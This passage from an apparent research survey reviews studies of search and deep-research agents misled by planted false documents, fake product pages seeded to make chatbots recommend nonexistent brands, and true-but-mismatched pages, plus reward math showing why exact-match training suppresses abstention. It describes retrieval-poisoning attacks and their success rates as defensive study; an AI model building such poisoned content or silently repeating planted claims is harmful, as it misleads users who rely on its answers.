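*DRNoise* includes a simple model of how a capable agent can fail by stopping early. Suppose that an agent needs *m* more searches to refute a false answer, and that before each one it stops with probability *s* and accepts that answer. If it always answers correctly once it has the refutation, then

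$$P(\text{false answer}) = 1-(1-s)^m$$

If the agent has a 20% chance of stopping before each of five searches, it gives the false answer 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, of the time. The same agent could score 100% on the clean corpus, where it finds no direct answer that would make it stop early. A higher search limit wouldn't help this agent, just as it didn't help Search-R1. The formula doesn't cover cases like Rook Machining, where the agent already had the refutation.

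GPT-5.4's accuracy depended heavily on how it received the evidence. When the researchers replaced one chain of records with a report that states the true answer, accuracy with the false document present rose from 12% to 63%. When they put all the records in the prompt, so that the model didn't have to search, it scored 100% without the false document and 91% with it. GPT-5.4 can weigh these records against the false claim, but it rarely does so when it also has to find them.

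### One false article at the top of the results

In Shah and Ozgur's miniature web, one false article at the top of the first search's results greatly reduced accuracy, even though the agent had no practical limit on searches. Each arrow in the table points from the result without that article to the result with it.

| Model | Correct (%) | Tool calls per question | Calibration error | Estimated confidence (%) |
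|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1 → 18.2 | 6.45 → 6.61 | 0.30 → 0.64 | 95 → 82 |
| o3 | 48.4 → 16.7 | 3.88 → 4.23 | 0.19 → 0.48 | 68 → 65 |
| o1 | 39.0 → 8.4 | 1.83 → 1.86 | 0.34 → 0.65 | 73 → 73 |
| GPT-4o | 27.2 → 3.8 | 1.14 → 1.13 | 0.51 → 0.73 | 79 → 76 |

Two smaller models, o4-mini and o1-mini, almost never used the tools and scored close to zero in both conditions, so their results can't show an effect. The other four lost 65% to 86% of their original accuracy, far more than the people who tried the questions did.

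Each model also stated its confidence in its answer. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, calculated here within ten bands of confidence. The last column estimates each model's average confidence by adding calibration error to overall accuracy. This estimate is correct if the model is overconfident in every band and too high otherwise. By this estimate, GPT-5 became less confident when it encountered the false article, but its confidence still averaged about 82% while it got 18% of the questions right. The other models' confidence hardly changed.

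The number of tool calls (searches and article reads) barely changed either. Shah and Ozgur take this as a sign that the models don't investigate conflicts, but the average could hide shorter searches on some questions and longer ones on others. Their results also don't show how often a model opened a true article, so some failures may have occurred because the model never read the true evidence. Even after 162 tool calls on one question, though, GPT-5 still put the events in the wrong order.

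Shah and Ozgur suggest that models trust a result because it ranks first, but they tested only the top position. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the position in *Is Deep Research Reliable?* and found almost no effect. Research agents adopted a false conclusion in 66.2% of reports when the planted documents came first in the results and 64.5% when they came last. The false article's content probably matters more than its rank.

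GPT-5 did much better in Dong and colleagues' live-web test, perhaps because they chose cases that had misled a much smaller model. In the miniature web, the false article was about the exact topic of the question and gave invented figures, study names and quotations. A model can't tell that such details are false from how plausible they sound.

### From planted documents to finished reports

Writing a report takes many steps, so an agent has several chances to question or drop a false claim. Zhu and colleagues measured how often such claims survive. For each of 100 research tasks, they had a language model invent one false conclusion and write documents supporting it. In total, 5,933 documents passed their checks. In a task about simulating catalysts in an electric field, the documents claim that a chemistry program has a new feature that solves the problem, but no such feature exists.

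A report counts as adopting the conclusion only if it presents that conclusion as its own finding. The language-model judge's labels matched those of human annotators on 99.7% of 300 sampled reports.

Two open research frameworks, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each ran with three models. None of their reports reached the false conclusion without planted documents. An average of 54.7% did with one planted document, and 61.0% did with up to three. Allowing four or five made no further difference. The table shows percentages for the condition with up to three planted documents.

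| Framework and model | Retrieved a planted document | Adopted the conclusion after retrieving one | Adopted the conclusion overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebThinker, Intern-S1-Pro | 72.0 | 76.4 | 55.0 |
| WebThinker, Qwen3.5-397B | 98.0 | 51.0 | 50.0 |
| WebThinker, DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 92.0 | 65.2 | 60.0 |
| DeerFlow, Intern-S1-Pro | 94.0 | 80.9 | 76.0 |
| DeerFlow, Qwen3.5-397B | 97.0 | 61.9 | 60.0 |
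| DeerFlow, DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 96.0 | 67.7 | 65.0 |

The last column is the product of the two before it. Intern-S1-Pro adopted the planted documents' conclusions less often in WebThinker than in DeerFlow, mainly because it retrieved those documents less often. Once it had retrieved one, it was almost as likely to adopt the conclusion as in DeerFlow.

All three models can recognise these documents as false when that is their task. Zhu and colleagues had five models with search access, including the three in the table, check every document, and kept only the documents that all five rejected. The perfect detection rate therefore results from this selection, but it rules out the explanation that the falsehoods were too subtle for the models to detect.

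Timing had a much larger effect than rank. The agents adopted the conclusion in 40.5% of reports when the documents appeared in the first search and in 85.5% when they appeared after the last search, just before the agent wrote its report. Further research may have corrected the early claims or only made them less prominent among the agent's notes.

A source's appearance affected these agents somewhat, though it had not affected Search-R1. The adoption rate was 61.0% for documents attributed to prestigious institutions and 46.2% for those from low-authority sources. In *DRNoise*, GPT-5.4 deferred to the false claim 84% of the time when it came from a trade publication and 54% of the time when it came from an anonymous forum post. An official audit report was no more persuasive than the trade publication.

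Zhu and colleagues also tested the closed system Gemini Deep Research. It adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports with one planted document and 54% with three. With low-authority sources, the rate was 8%. The researchers couldn't alter its search results, so they supplied the documents through its interface for local sources and left its web search on. Gemini may treat documents a user supplies differently from pages it finds itself, so these figures are hard to compare with the others.

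### Invented products with several supporting pages

Copies of a claim are a greater problem when they look like independent support. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with product recommendations. The paper cites a televised Chinese consumer investigation from March 2026 that seeded the web with reviews of Apollo-9, a nonexistent fitness tracker. Several chatbots then recommended it.

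The benchmark contains 154 invented brands of products such as sunscreen and power banks, with an average of five planted pages per brand among 72,039 real web pages. The planted pages come in three versions that give the false claim increasing apparent support, while the brand, the claim and the number of pages stay the same. In the first version, the pages only assert the claim. In the second, they present it in plausible guides and rankings. In the third, they also seem to corroborate one another with ratings, certificates and user feedback.

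The table shows how often each model recommended an invented brand, as a percentage of the runs in which it saw one. Even a weak recommendation such as "worth considering" counts.

| Model | Direct claim | Plausible context | Apparent corroboration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7 | 38.6 | 51.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3 | 47.6 | 46.8 |
| Kimi-K3 | 37.5 | 32.3 | 35.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 35.9 | 37.7 | 43.8 |
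| MiniMax-M3 | 43.8 | 37.7 | 40.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7 | 50.0 | 60.9 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 59.4 | 63.8 | 65.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.6 | 45.2 | 31.7 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 59.7 | 59.3 | 69.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 53.1 | 67.7 | 64.5 |

The average rises from 43% to 48% and then 51%. The percentages imply only about 60 runs per cell, with a sampling error of about 12 points either way, so small reversals such as Kimi-K3's could easily be chance. The models' ability to recognise unreliable evidence, as scored by a judging model, changed more sharply, falling from 1.02 out of 2 for direct claims to 0.33 for apparent corroboration.

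The agents obtained new, independent evidence about the invented brand in only about 2% of runs. They rarely checked, but checking was also difficult because no genuine page reviews a brand that doesn't exist. An agent that searches for the brand by name will probably find more of the planted pages. Its best evidence that the brand is fake is that no source outside those pages mentions it.

Bi and colleagues also tested Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-27B with the search loop and with a single search that returned full pages. Both models recommended invented brands less often with the loop, so the advantage Korn found with a single false passage can extend to several pages that support the same claim. But the loop did little to help the models recognize unreliable evidence, so they often avoided the brand without identifying what was wrong with the evidence for it.

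### True pages that answer a different question

A page can mislead an agent without containing anything false. *Lazy Grounding* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent looking for the official winner of an Oscar for Best Picture. The agent finds a page about the film that the presenters initially announced by mistake, and gives that film as its answer.

The researchers altered benchmark questions slightly so that the correct answer changed. One original question asks how many studio albums the singer Mercedes Sosa released between 2000 and 2009. In the altered version, the period begins in 2001 and the answer is two. For each question, they added ten pages about the altered version to the pool of search results and then asked the original question. A careful reader could notice the different date from the page alone.

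The test covered three models, with 100 questions from each of four benchmarks and three runs per condition. Accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 points, much less than in the tests with false documents. On average, it fell by about nine points for both GPT-5 mini and Tongyi DeepResearch, a specialised research model with about 30 billion parameters, but by less than one point for Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini's accuracy rose from 43.0% to 52.3% on one benchmark, and in at least one case the model used the nearby answer as a clue to the right one.

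Tongyi's score fell the most, from 69.3% to 52.0% on XBench, where it gave the answer to the nearby question in 27% of runs, compared with 7.7% for Gemini. In a separate analysis of 100 questions, both models were shown the added results for every question, but Tongyi opened at least one of the added pages for 74 questions and Gemini for only two. Gemini's advantage may come as much from which pages it chose to open as from how carefully it read them.

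Misreading true pages explains only part of the fall in accuracy. The search tool returned only ten results from a pool of genuine and added pages, so the added pages could push out useful ones. Human checkers confirmed the altered answer as correct for only 34 of 40 sampled questions, which suggests that some of the supposedly true pages contained errors. All 40 altered answers were wrong for the original question, so the test still measures whether an agent gives an answer that doesn't fit the user's question.

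### What the agent could use to resist

The studies differ in what the agent could use to counter the misleading page. Their error rates also have different denominators, so the rates in the table are only roughly comparable.

| Study | Evidence against the misleading page | How often agents went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| *DRNoise* | Two chains of records, neither of which states the answer | The four strongest models switched 73–98% of their correct answers |
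| Shah and Ozgur | True articles elsewhere in the miniature web | Four models lost 65–86% of their original accuracy |
| Zhu and colleagues | The live web, where no page may address the false claim | 50–76% of reports adopted it in the open frameworks |
| Bi and colleagues | Real pages about other products, but none about the invented brand | Models recommended the brand in 27–69% of runs where they saw it |
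| Zhang and colleagues | Genuine results, and a visible mismatch between the page and the question | Models gave the nearby answer in 5–36% of runs |

Agents did best when they could spot the problem on the misleading page itself and worst when they had to assemble the truth from several records. The studies used different models and questions, so this pattern could have other causes. The follow-up tests in *DRNoise* are better evidence because they used one model and one set of tasks. GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 12% to 63% and then 91% as the true evidence became easier to use.

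The same difference may explain why the agents in Yang and colleagues' audit resisted better when they had found the primary evidence, which states the true answer outright. In *DRNoise*, a true record may supply only a vendor code or an arrival time, which contradicts the false document only when the agent combines it with other records. Retrieving a true document is therefore a poor measure of whether an agent had the evidence to resist.

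Memory could also help more in some tests than in others. It probably helped little with Shah and Ozgur's filtered questions or with the supplier tasks, whose companies appear to be invented. Zhang and colleagues' questions mostly concern real facts, some of which the models may already know.

### Do newer or larger models do better?

Model size doesn't predict resistance to false documents in these studies. In Bi and colleagues' test, Qwen3.8-27B recommended invented brands in 27% to 45% of runs, depending on how well supported the brands appeared. The older Qwen3.5-397B, with almost 15 times as many parameters, did so in 53% to 68%. The newer model's advantage may come from its training, but Qwen3.6-35B, released between the two, did about as badly as Qwen3.5-397B.

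General ability doesn't reliably predict whether an agent will follow a false document either. Zhu and colleagues ranked their three models by a public intelligence index. The middle-ranked Qwen3.5-397B adopted the fewest false conclusions in both frameworks, while the top-ranked DeepSeek-V4 Pro adopted the most in WebThinker. In *DRNoise*, DeepSeek V4 Flash had the second-highest accuracy without the false document but deferred to it the most when it was present. In Shah and Ozgur's test, GPT-5 kept more correct answers than the older OpenAI models, but o3 lost a smaller share of its correct answers.

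Bi and colleagues could turn reasoning on and off in two models, and both recommended invented brands less often when they reasoned before answering. Kimi-K3's rate fell from 47.8% to 38.1% and Qwen3.8-27B's from 50.3% to 34.2%. Wang and colleagues had found that reasoning models were usually no more robust to noisy search results than other models, so the benefit may depend on the task.

Zhang and colleagues' test showed no clear effect of specialised research training. Averaged over the four benchmarks, Tongyi DeepResearch gave the nearby answer in about 25% of runs, compared with 22% for GPT-5 mini and 9% for Gemini 3 Flash. The models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of training.

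## Do agents report conflicting or missing evidence, or adopt the false answer silently?

When Search-R1 adopts a false answer, it usually doesn't report that evidence is conflicting or missing. Its reasoning almost never expresses doubt about a document, and under its own prompt it almost never abstains. Prompted agents sometimes give the right answer and warn the user that a source contradicts it, but such warnings probably appeared in fewer than one in ten responses in the only experiment that counted them.

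### Four responses to a conflict

Suppose an agent working on the perfume question retrieves a biography that lists Britney Spears's birthplace as McComb and a false page that lists it as Baton Rouge. The agent can notice the conflict in its reasoning, report it to the user, resolve it correctly, or abstain. It can do any of these without the others, as the invented responses in the table illustrate.

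| Reasoning | Answer to the user | Noticed | Reported | Correct | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the false page | Baton Rouge, Louisiana | No | No | No | No |
| Uses only the biography | McComb, Mississippi | No | No | Yes | No |
| Compares the pages and trusts the biography | McComb, Mississippi | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Compares the pages and trusts the biography | McComb, Mississippi, although one page names Baton Rouge | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
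| Compares the pages and trusts the false one | Baton Rouge, Louisiana; older pages wrongly name McComb | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Cannot decide between the pages | I do not know | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Cannot decide between the pages | My sources name both McComb and Baton Rouge, and I cannot tell which is right | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

A study that measures only accuracy would score the three McComb answers the same, although one depended on luck and only one warned the user.

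An outcome reward can also discourage agents from reporting conflicting evidence. Under exact match, "McComb, Mississippi" scores 1, but "McComb, Mississippi, although one page names Baton Rouge" scores 0 because it no longer equals the reference answer. Under F1, the word-overlap score used to train R1-Searcher, the warning lowers the reward from 1 to 2 × 2/(2 + 8), or 0.4. Training on either reward therefore favours a final answer without the warning. An agent could still discuss the conflict in its reasoning without lowering its reward, but a user who sees only the final answer would not learn about it.

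### How often answers point out a contradiction

Korn measured how often GPT-5-mini flagged a contradiction in each of his four designs. A judging model sorted every response into one of seven categories:

- correct, with no mention of a conflict;
- correct, with the contradiction explicitly flagged;
- hedging, which means giving both answers without choosing;
- leaning towards the correct answer;
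- leaning towards the wrong answer;
- confidently wrong;
- no definite answer.

Korn considers the ideal response to be a correct answer that flags the contradiction. The table shows how often this happened with his stronger false passage, which also claims that the sources giving the true answer are outdated. All figures are percentages of the 921 questions.

| Design | Correct and flagged, according to the judge | Correct and flagged, estimated | All correct answers |
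|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pipeline | 7.5 | 3.6 | 16.5 |
| Agent | 14.9 | 7.2 | 51.5 |
| Recursive | 12.7 | 6.2 | 69.1 |
| Debate | 21.6 | 10.5 | 26.8 |

The judge's figures are too high. Korn compared its labels with human ones on 384 responses and found that only about 48.5% of the responses it had placed in this category belonged there. This share is the judge's precision. Its recall, the share of real cases that it found, was close to 100%. The true rate follows from the two:

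$$\text{true rate} = \text{reported rate} \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

For the agent, this gives 14.9% × 0.485, or about 7.2%. The judge missed almost no real cases, so nearly all of its errors inflate the count, and the reported rates are upper bounds.

The estimates are rough. The 384 responses came from all four designs, with and without false passages, and the judge may be more precise when there is a real contradiction to find. It may also be more precise for some designs than others, so the small gap between the agent and the recursive design is weak evidence of a real difference.

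Even the judge's inflated figures imply that the agent didn't flag the contradiction in at least 71% of its correct answers, and that the recursive design didn't in about 82% of its own. The user still gets the right answer, but whoever maintains the documents doesn't find out that one of them is false.

Hedging responses mention a conflict by definition, and wrong answers can mention one too, but neither belongs in this category. At most 137 of the agent's responses flagged the contradiction and answered correctly, fewer than the roughly 170 wrong answers that repeated words such as "outdated" from the false passage. A user who reads that older sources are wrong learns that sources disagree, but also gets a false reason to dismiss the true ones. Counting every mention of a conflict as a success would therefore reward some of the most misleading answers.

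### Doubts in the reasoning

Korn's categories describe what agents tell the user, while Rousseau and colleagues looked for doubts in the agents' reasoning. They sampled 15,400 of the 335,274 reasoning steps in their tests, taking 100 for each combination of system, document condition and question set. They then used GPT-5-mini to classify whether each sampled step expressed concern that a source was untrustworthy, irrelevant or false.

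Search-R1 and AutoRefine almost never expressed any of these concerns. This is more surprising for AutoRefine, because it refines the evidence in a separate step after each search and could naturally raise them there. SpiqaDR and ASearcher mostly commented on relevance and seldom on trustworthiness or factuality. GPT-5-nano generally expressed more concerns at higher reasoning effort, but GPT-5-mini showed no clear pattern.

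SpiqaDR often reported that its documents were unhelpful but answered anyway. When every document was irrelevant, it pointed this out in nearly 80% of sampled steps on BrowseComp-Plus and nearly 100% on HotpotQA, yet it still gave a confident wrong answer in more than half of its runs. Rousseau and colleagues also found no clear link across systems between expressing concerns and answering correctly.

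The sampled steps did not necessarily come after a bad document, so the rates don't measure how often an agent reacts to one. OpenAI also provides only summaries of its models' reasoning, while the open agents' reasoning is fully visible, so the two groups are hard to compare.

An agent may be affected by documents even if it expresses no doubt about them. Search-R1 searched more often on HotpotQA when the documents were irrelevant, although it hardly ever said that they were.

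### Abstaining when the evidence is missing

When Yang and colleagues deleted the evidence for the answers from the corpus, seven released search agents using their own prompts abstained on at most 0.2% of questions. Their abstention detector accepted ordinary phrases such as "insufficient information" as well as the word that the researchers' prompt asks for, so the low rate isn't just due to agents wording their abstentions differently.

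The scoring can still miss a weaker expression of doubt. One question was about the childhood nickname that the American football player Colin Kaepernick preferred. With the evidence deleted, Search-R1 tried three similar queries and then gave a hedged reply, which was scored as a wrong answer. Qwen2.5-7B, after exact-match training, made up a plausible nickname.

Training rewarded AWA-RL for abstaining, but it never abstained on the 507 deleted-evidence questions that Yang and colleagues examined in detail. It guessed wrongly on 26.8%, ran into the length limit on 13.6%, and requested a fifth search on the other 59.6%, despite a limit of four. Raising the search limit to eight increased its abstention rate to only about 0.5%. Many of these runs avoided a false answer but gave the user no explanation.

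The prompt matters a great deal. When Yang and colleagues gave Search-R1 a prompt that permits abstention, it abstained on 36.6% of the deleted-evidence questions. But it also abstained on 30.2% when the evidence was intact. If the evidence were missing for half of all questions, an abstention would raise the probability that it was missing only from 50% to about 55%:

$$\frac{36.6}{36.6+30.2} \approx 0.55$$

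Some of the abstentions with intact evidence were probably justified, because Search-R1 may not have retrieved the evidence even though it was in the corpus. Under its own prompt, it answered only about 26% of these questions correctly. An agent that has found nothing useful should abstain. A fairer test would compare runs that retrieved the evidence with runs that didn't.

Search-R1 seems to abstain more often on questions it would get wrong, even though deleting the evidence hardly changes how often it abstains. On seven ordinary question sets, it answered an average of 38.4% of questions correctly under its own prompt. When allowed to abstain, it answered 34.3% correctly, and 44.0% of the answers it gave were right, which implies that it declined about 22% of the questions. If its other answers stayed the same, only about a fifth of the answers it withheld would have been right.

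Allowing a model to abstain doesn't help if training still rewards only correct answers. Exact-match training cut Qwen2.5-7B's abstention rate from 47% to 3–14% even though the prompt permitted abstention, and in Yang and colleagues' main results the trained model abstained on only 1.4% of the deleted-evidence questions. Search-R1's own prompt never offered the option, so its training had no chance to discourage abstention, which may be why a new prompt could partly restore it. Even with the new prompt, Search-R1 abstained 5 to 15 percentage points less often than the model it started from on all seven ordinary question sets.

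### Why exact match removes abstention

Consider a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. The number λ sets how much a wrong answer costs compared with what a correct one gains. If the agent's best answer has probability *p* of being right, answering has an expected reward of

$$p \times 1 + (1-p)\times(-\lambda) = p(1+\lambda)-\lambda$$

Abstaining always earns 0, so answering pays when

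$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

| Cost of a wrong answer (λ) | Answering pays when *p* is above | Expected reward for answering when *p* = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact match) | 0% | +0.30 |
| 0.1 | 9.1% | +0.23 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.40 |

Exact match doesn't penalize wrong answers, so any guess that might be right has a higher expected reward than abstaining. If "Houston" has a 5% chance of being the singer's birthplace, answering "Houston" earns 0.05 on average, while "I do not know" earns 0. A small penalty for wrong answers changes this only slightly. With λ = 0.1, an agent whose guesses are wrong nine times out of ten still earns more on average by guessing than by abstaining.

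GRPO trains this preference into the model. If one attempt in a group of five guesses correctly, one abstains and three are wrong, the correct guess gets an advantage of +2, while the abstention and the wrong answers each get −0.5. An abstention can never score above the group's average, so training never reinforces abstaining directly and makes it less likely whenever another attempt succeeds. Training also discourages wrong answers, but it reinforces the attempts that answer correctly.

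The same loss appears outside search. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) reports that reinforcement fine-tuning made models less likely to refuse questions that have no answer, according to Yang and colleagues' summary. Retrieved documents can't be the cause there, which supports the explanation based on rewards.

The derivation above assumes that every training question has an answer, as in Search-R1's training. Yang and colleagues also trained models on a mixture that included deleted-evidence questions, for which abstaining earned +1. Even with no penalty for wrong answers, the resulting model abstained on 31.3% of the deleted-evidence test questions.

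A small extension of the formula accounts for this. Let *d* be the probability that the evidence is missing, so that abstaining earns the reward. The expected reward for abstaining is then *d*, and answering pays only when

$$p > \frac{\lambda+d}{1+\lambda}$$

With no penalty for wrong answers (λ = 0), an agent should answer only if the probability that its best answer is right, *p*, exceeds the probability that the evidence is missing, *d*. If it sees a 25% chance that the evidence is missing, it should abstain unless its best answer has a better than 25% chance of being right. An exact-match reward on only answerable questions therefore removes the incentive to abstain, but training can restore it by including questions where abstaining is correct, even without a penalty for wrong answers.

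These thresholds describe the best choice for a given *p*, but a trained agent may estimate *p* badly. After reading eight pages that name Baton Rouge, an agent might judge that answer 90% likely to be right. It would give the answer even with λ = 1, because 90% is above the 50% threshold. A penalty can discourage answers that the agent considers doubtful, but it can't by itself make the agent doubt a falsehood that many pages repeat.

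### Refusing too often

An agent that refused whenever its documents disagreed would rarely state a planted answer, but anyone could stop it from answering by adding one false page. When all of the documents in Rousseau and colleagues' simulator were false, the agent had no reliable source to find, so refusing was reasonable unless it already knew the answer. A refusal is excessive if the agent could have found good evidence for an answer.

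In *The Web Doesn't Sit Still*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested agents running on general models in a controlled search environment. They added planted documents to the search results without changing the underlying corpus. A language-model judge read each agent's full reasoning and labelled it direct adoption, cognitive paralysis, refuted or neutral. The researchers count both direct adoption and cognitive paralysis as signs of a compromised agent, and compare paralysis to a denial-of-service attack, which stops a system from doing its job.

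The table shows percentages for HotpotQA from the third round of testing, in one of two test conditions. The researchers revised the planted documents between rounds. The last column is 100% minus the percentages of correct answers and successful attacks.

| Model | Correct without planted documents | Correct with them | Attack success | Neither correct nor a successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
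| Qwen-Turbo | 90 | 35 | 36 | 29 |
| Qwen3-Max | 92 | 22 | 11 | 67 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 88 | 9 | 6 | 85 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 93 | 47 | 5 | 48 |
| GLM-5.1 | 92 | 79 | 3 | 18 |

The attack success rate alone makes DeepSeek-V3.2 look very robust, but the model lost nearly all of its correct answers. A low attack success rate can therefore hide a large loss of useful answers. The last column may include unrelated wrong answers and unfinished runs as well as paralysis, which Wang, Liu and colleagues measure with a separate rate.

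How the agent failed also depended on the planted documents. With documents from an older, fixed method, DeepSeek-V3.2 answered 37% of questions correctly and the attack succeeded on 55%, so only 8% fell in neither group. One possible reason for the difference is that the researchers also warned the agent in each round by adding a description of the previous round's false documents to its system prompt. Such a warning could make an agent suspicious of genuine pages too, but these results don't isolate its effect.

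Researchers disagree about how to score a response that leaves the question open. Korn ranks hedging as safer than giving no answer, since the user sees the correct answer next to the wrong one. He concedes that hedging could be more dangerous where people may act on any answer they see. Rousseau and colleagues' reliability-aware score gives full credit for abstaining when no document is reliable. Wang, Liu and colleagues count an agent left unable to answer as a success for the attacker. Much of this disagreement comes from differences between the tests, because the genuine pages were still in the corpus in Wang, Liu and colleagues' test.

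Debate among several copies of a model seems especially prone to excessive refusal. Even when the corpus contained nothing false, Korn's debate design hedged between answers on 29.6% of questions and gave no definite answer on 11.7%. Yang and colleagues applied MADAM-RAG, the method on which Korn based his design, to Qwen2.5-7B, and it abstained on 76% of their multi-hop questions with a clean corpus and on 66.0% of ordinary questions.

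On the ordinary questions, debate raised the share of the model's answers that were correct from 41.1% to 55.7%. But the share of all questions that it answered correctly fell from 28.8% to 18.9%, so the extra caution eliminated about a third of its correct answers. Part of this loss may occur because each copy of the model starts with a single document, and a multi-hop answer may need two. On the perfume question, a copy that has only the page about the fragrance can't name a birthplace, and a copy that has only Spears's biography can't identify her as the singer in question. Both can correctly report that their own document is insufficient, even though the two documents together contain the answer.

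## Which changes to training or filtering make agents harder to mislead?

Training an agent to keep searching until it finds the primary evidence can halve how often it adopts a repeated falsehood. A filter that discards clusters of similar passages works even better when there are many copies of the falsehood, but it often leaves the agent with nothing to base an answer on. Both results come from Yang and colleagues' echo audit, which tested several remedies. Other researchers have mostly tested their remedies on ordinary benchmarks without added false documents.

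### Fixes that leave the model unchanged

Yang and colleagues added five defences to Qwen2.5-7B without retraining it. All figures in the table are percentages, and the last two columns cover all questions.

| Defence | Deference, 1 echo | Deference, 8 echoes | Reach, 8 echoes | Correct, 8 echoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 58.8 | 7.1 | 5.5 |
| Warning in the prompt | 42.1 | 61.0 | 7.9 | 4.7 |
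| Near-duplicate removal | 41.3 | 63.0 | 7.1 | 4.8 |
| Provenance gate | 44.9 | 59.4 | 7.6 | 5.8 |
| TrustRAG | 35.4 | 22.8 | 11.4 | 9.4 |
| Debate (MADAM-RAG) | 7.4 | 48.4 | 7.0 | 2.8 |

The warning, duplicate removal and the provenance gate made no clear difference. Duplicate removal looks for nearly identical text, and the provenance gate, from *Evidence Laundering*, merges pages that share a template. The echoes are paraphrases with no common template, so neither method catches many of them.

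TrustRAG, a defence designed for standard retrieval pipelines, groups similar passages and discards the groups that look planted. It needs several copies to work well, and with one echo it lowered deference by only about six points. With eight echoes, it lowered deference by 36 points but raised the share of correct answers by only four points.

Filtering out false passages does not retrieve the true one. For the question about when William Flannery's employer, Hearst, entered publishing, TrustRAG removed the passages that repeated the wrong year, 1890, but none of the remaining passages gave the true year, 1887, so the model abstained. If all three passages from a search repeat a false answer, removing them leaves none, and the true passage is still further down the ranking or reachable only with a different query.

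A filter can help the agent find that passage if it removes others before the software cuts the ranking to three, because lower-ranked passages then move up. Yang and colleagues tested such a filter, which drops passages too close in meaning to a higher-ranked one. They tested it only in combination with their own trained agent. Reach rose from 25.8% to 36.2% and correct answers from 16.7% to 20.2%, while deference stayed at about 29%. The filter still depends on the agent's queries, since Hearst's article may rank very low for a query about Flannery.

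Filters like TrustRAG, which treat agreement among passages as suspicious, sometimes discard groups of true passages too. With eight true echoes in the corpus, TrustRAG cut the model's accuracy from 51.7% to 25.1% on one set of questions and from 42.5% to 20.8% on the other. It also lowered accuracy slightly when the added pages were three paraphrases of the primary evidence.

Debate did very well against one echo but poorly against eight. Because it often abstains, even on a clean corpus, its deference rates are based on few questions. With eight echoes, it answered only half as many questions correctly as the undefended model.

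### How EchoSpec trains an agent

Yang and colleagues' training method, also called EchoSpec, changes how the agent searches. It uses 3,968 multi-hop questions whose supporting articles are known. For each question, the researchers can change the corpus in five ways, and they know the right response to each change. The Hearst question, though it comes from the test set, illustrates all five changes.

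| Change to the corpus | On the Hearst question | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate the evidence | Add paraphrases of the passage that gives 1887 | 1887 |
| Add false echoes | Add unsupported pages that give 1890 | 1887 |
| Add true echoes | Add the same pages with 1887 swapped in | 1887 |
| Rewrite the evidence | Edit Hearst's article to say 1890 | 1890 |
| Delete the evidence | Hide every passage that gives the year | Abstain |

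No simple strategy works in all five cases. An agent that follows the majority fails when the repeated claim is false, and one that rejects every repeated claim risks failing when the claim is true. Answering from memory fails when the article has changed, and abstaining is right only when the evidence is gone.

The first stage of training uses demonstrations. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model already shows now and then, and untrained models rarely search past the first echoes. The researchers therefore gave a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, a private note naming the articles that lead to the answer, and recorded its searches. They kept a run only if it passed three checks:

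- It retrieved the primary evidence and gave the right answer, or searched at least three times before rightly abstaining.
- It searched for an article from the note only after the title had appeared in the question or in an earlier result.
- Its reasoning never mentioned the note.

The second check matters because a run that jumped straight from Flannery to Hearst would teach the smaller model to guess a name it had no way of knowing. After filtering, the researchers removed the note and trained the smaller model to imitate the remaining 3,582 runs.

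The second stage is reinforcement learning with a more detailed reward than exact match. A correct answer scores 1 if the agent retrieved the primary evidence and 0.25 if it didn't. A wrong answer scores −0.1. Abstaining scores 1 when the evidence is missing and 0 otherwise. The agent also gets a bonus for the articles it retrieves, regardless of its answer. On the Hearst question with false echoes, the rewards would be as follows.

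| Articles retrieved | Answer | Reward for the answer | Search bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flannery's and Hearst's | 1887 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 1.45 |
| Flannery's and Hearst's | Abstains | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Flannery's and Hearst's | 1890 | −0.10 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Flannery's only | 1887 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Neither | Abstains | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Neither | 1890 | −0.10 | 0.00 | −0.10 |

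The bonus doesn't depend on the answer, so it can't influence whether the agent answers or abstains, but the reduced reward for unsupported answers can. If the agent has found the evidence, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when its best answer has at least a 9% chance of being right. Without the evidence, a correct answer gets a reward of only 0.25, so the threshold rises to 0.1/(0.25 + 0.1), or about 29%. These figures assume that the corpus still contains the evidence. If it might not, abstaining becomes more attractive.

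### How standard training can cancel the penalty

GRPO, an algorithm that compares several attempts at one question, normally divides each attempt's advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Yang and colleagues show that this division can make the size of the penalty irrelevant.

Suppose that six attempts all fail to find the right answer. Two abstain and earn 0, and four answer wrongly and earn −λ, where λ is the penalty. (The search bonus is left out.) The mean reward is −4λ/6, and the standard deviation is λ√8/6. The advantages are then

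$$A_{\text{abstain}}=\frac{0+\tfrac{4}{6}\lambda}{\lambda\sqrt{8}/6}\approx+1.41 \qquad A_{\text{wrong}}=\frac{-\lambda+\tfrac{4}{6}\lambda}{\lambda\sqrt{8}/6}\approx-0.71$$

λ appears above and below the line and cancels. A penalty of 0.1 pushes the model towards abstaining exactly as hard as a penalty of 10.

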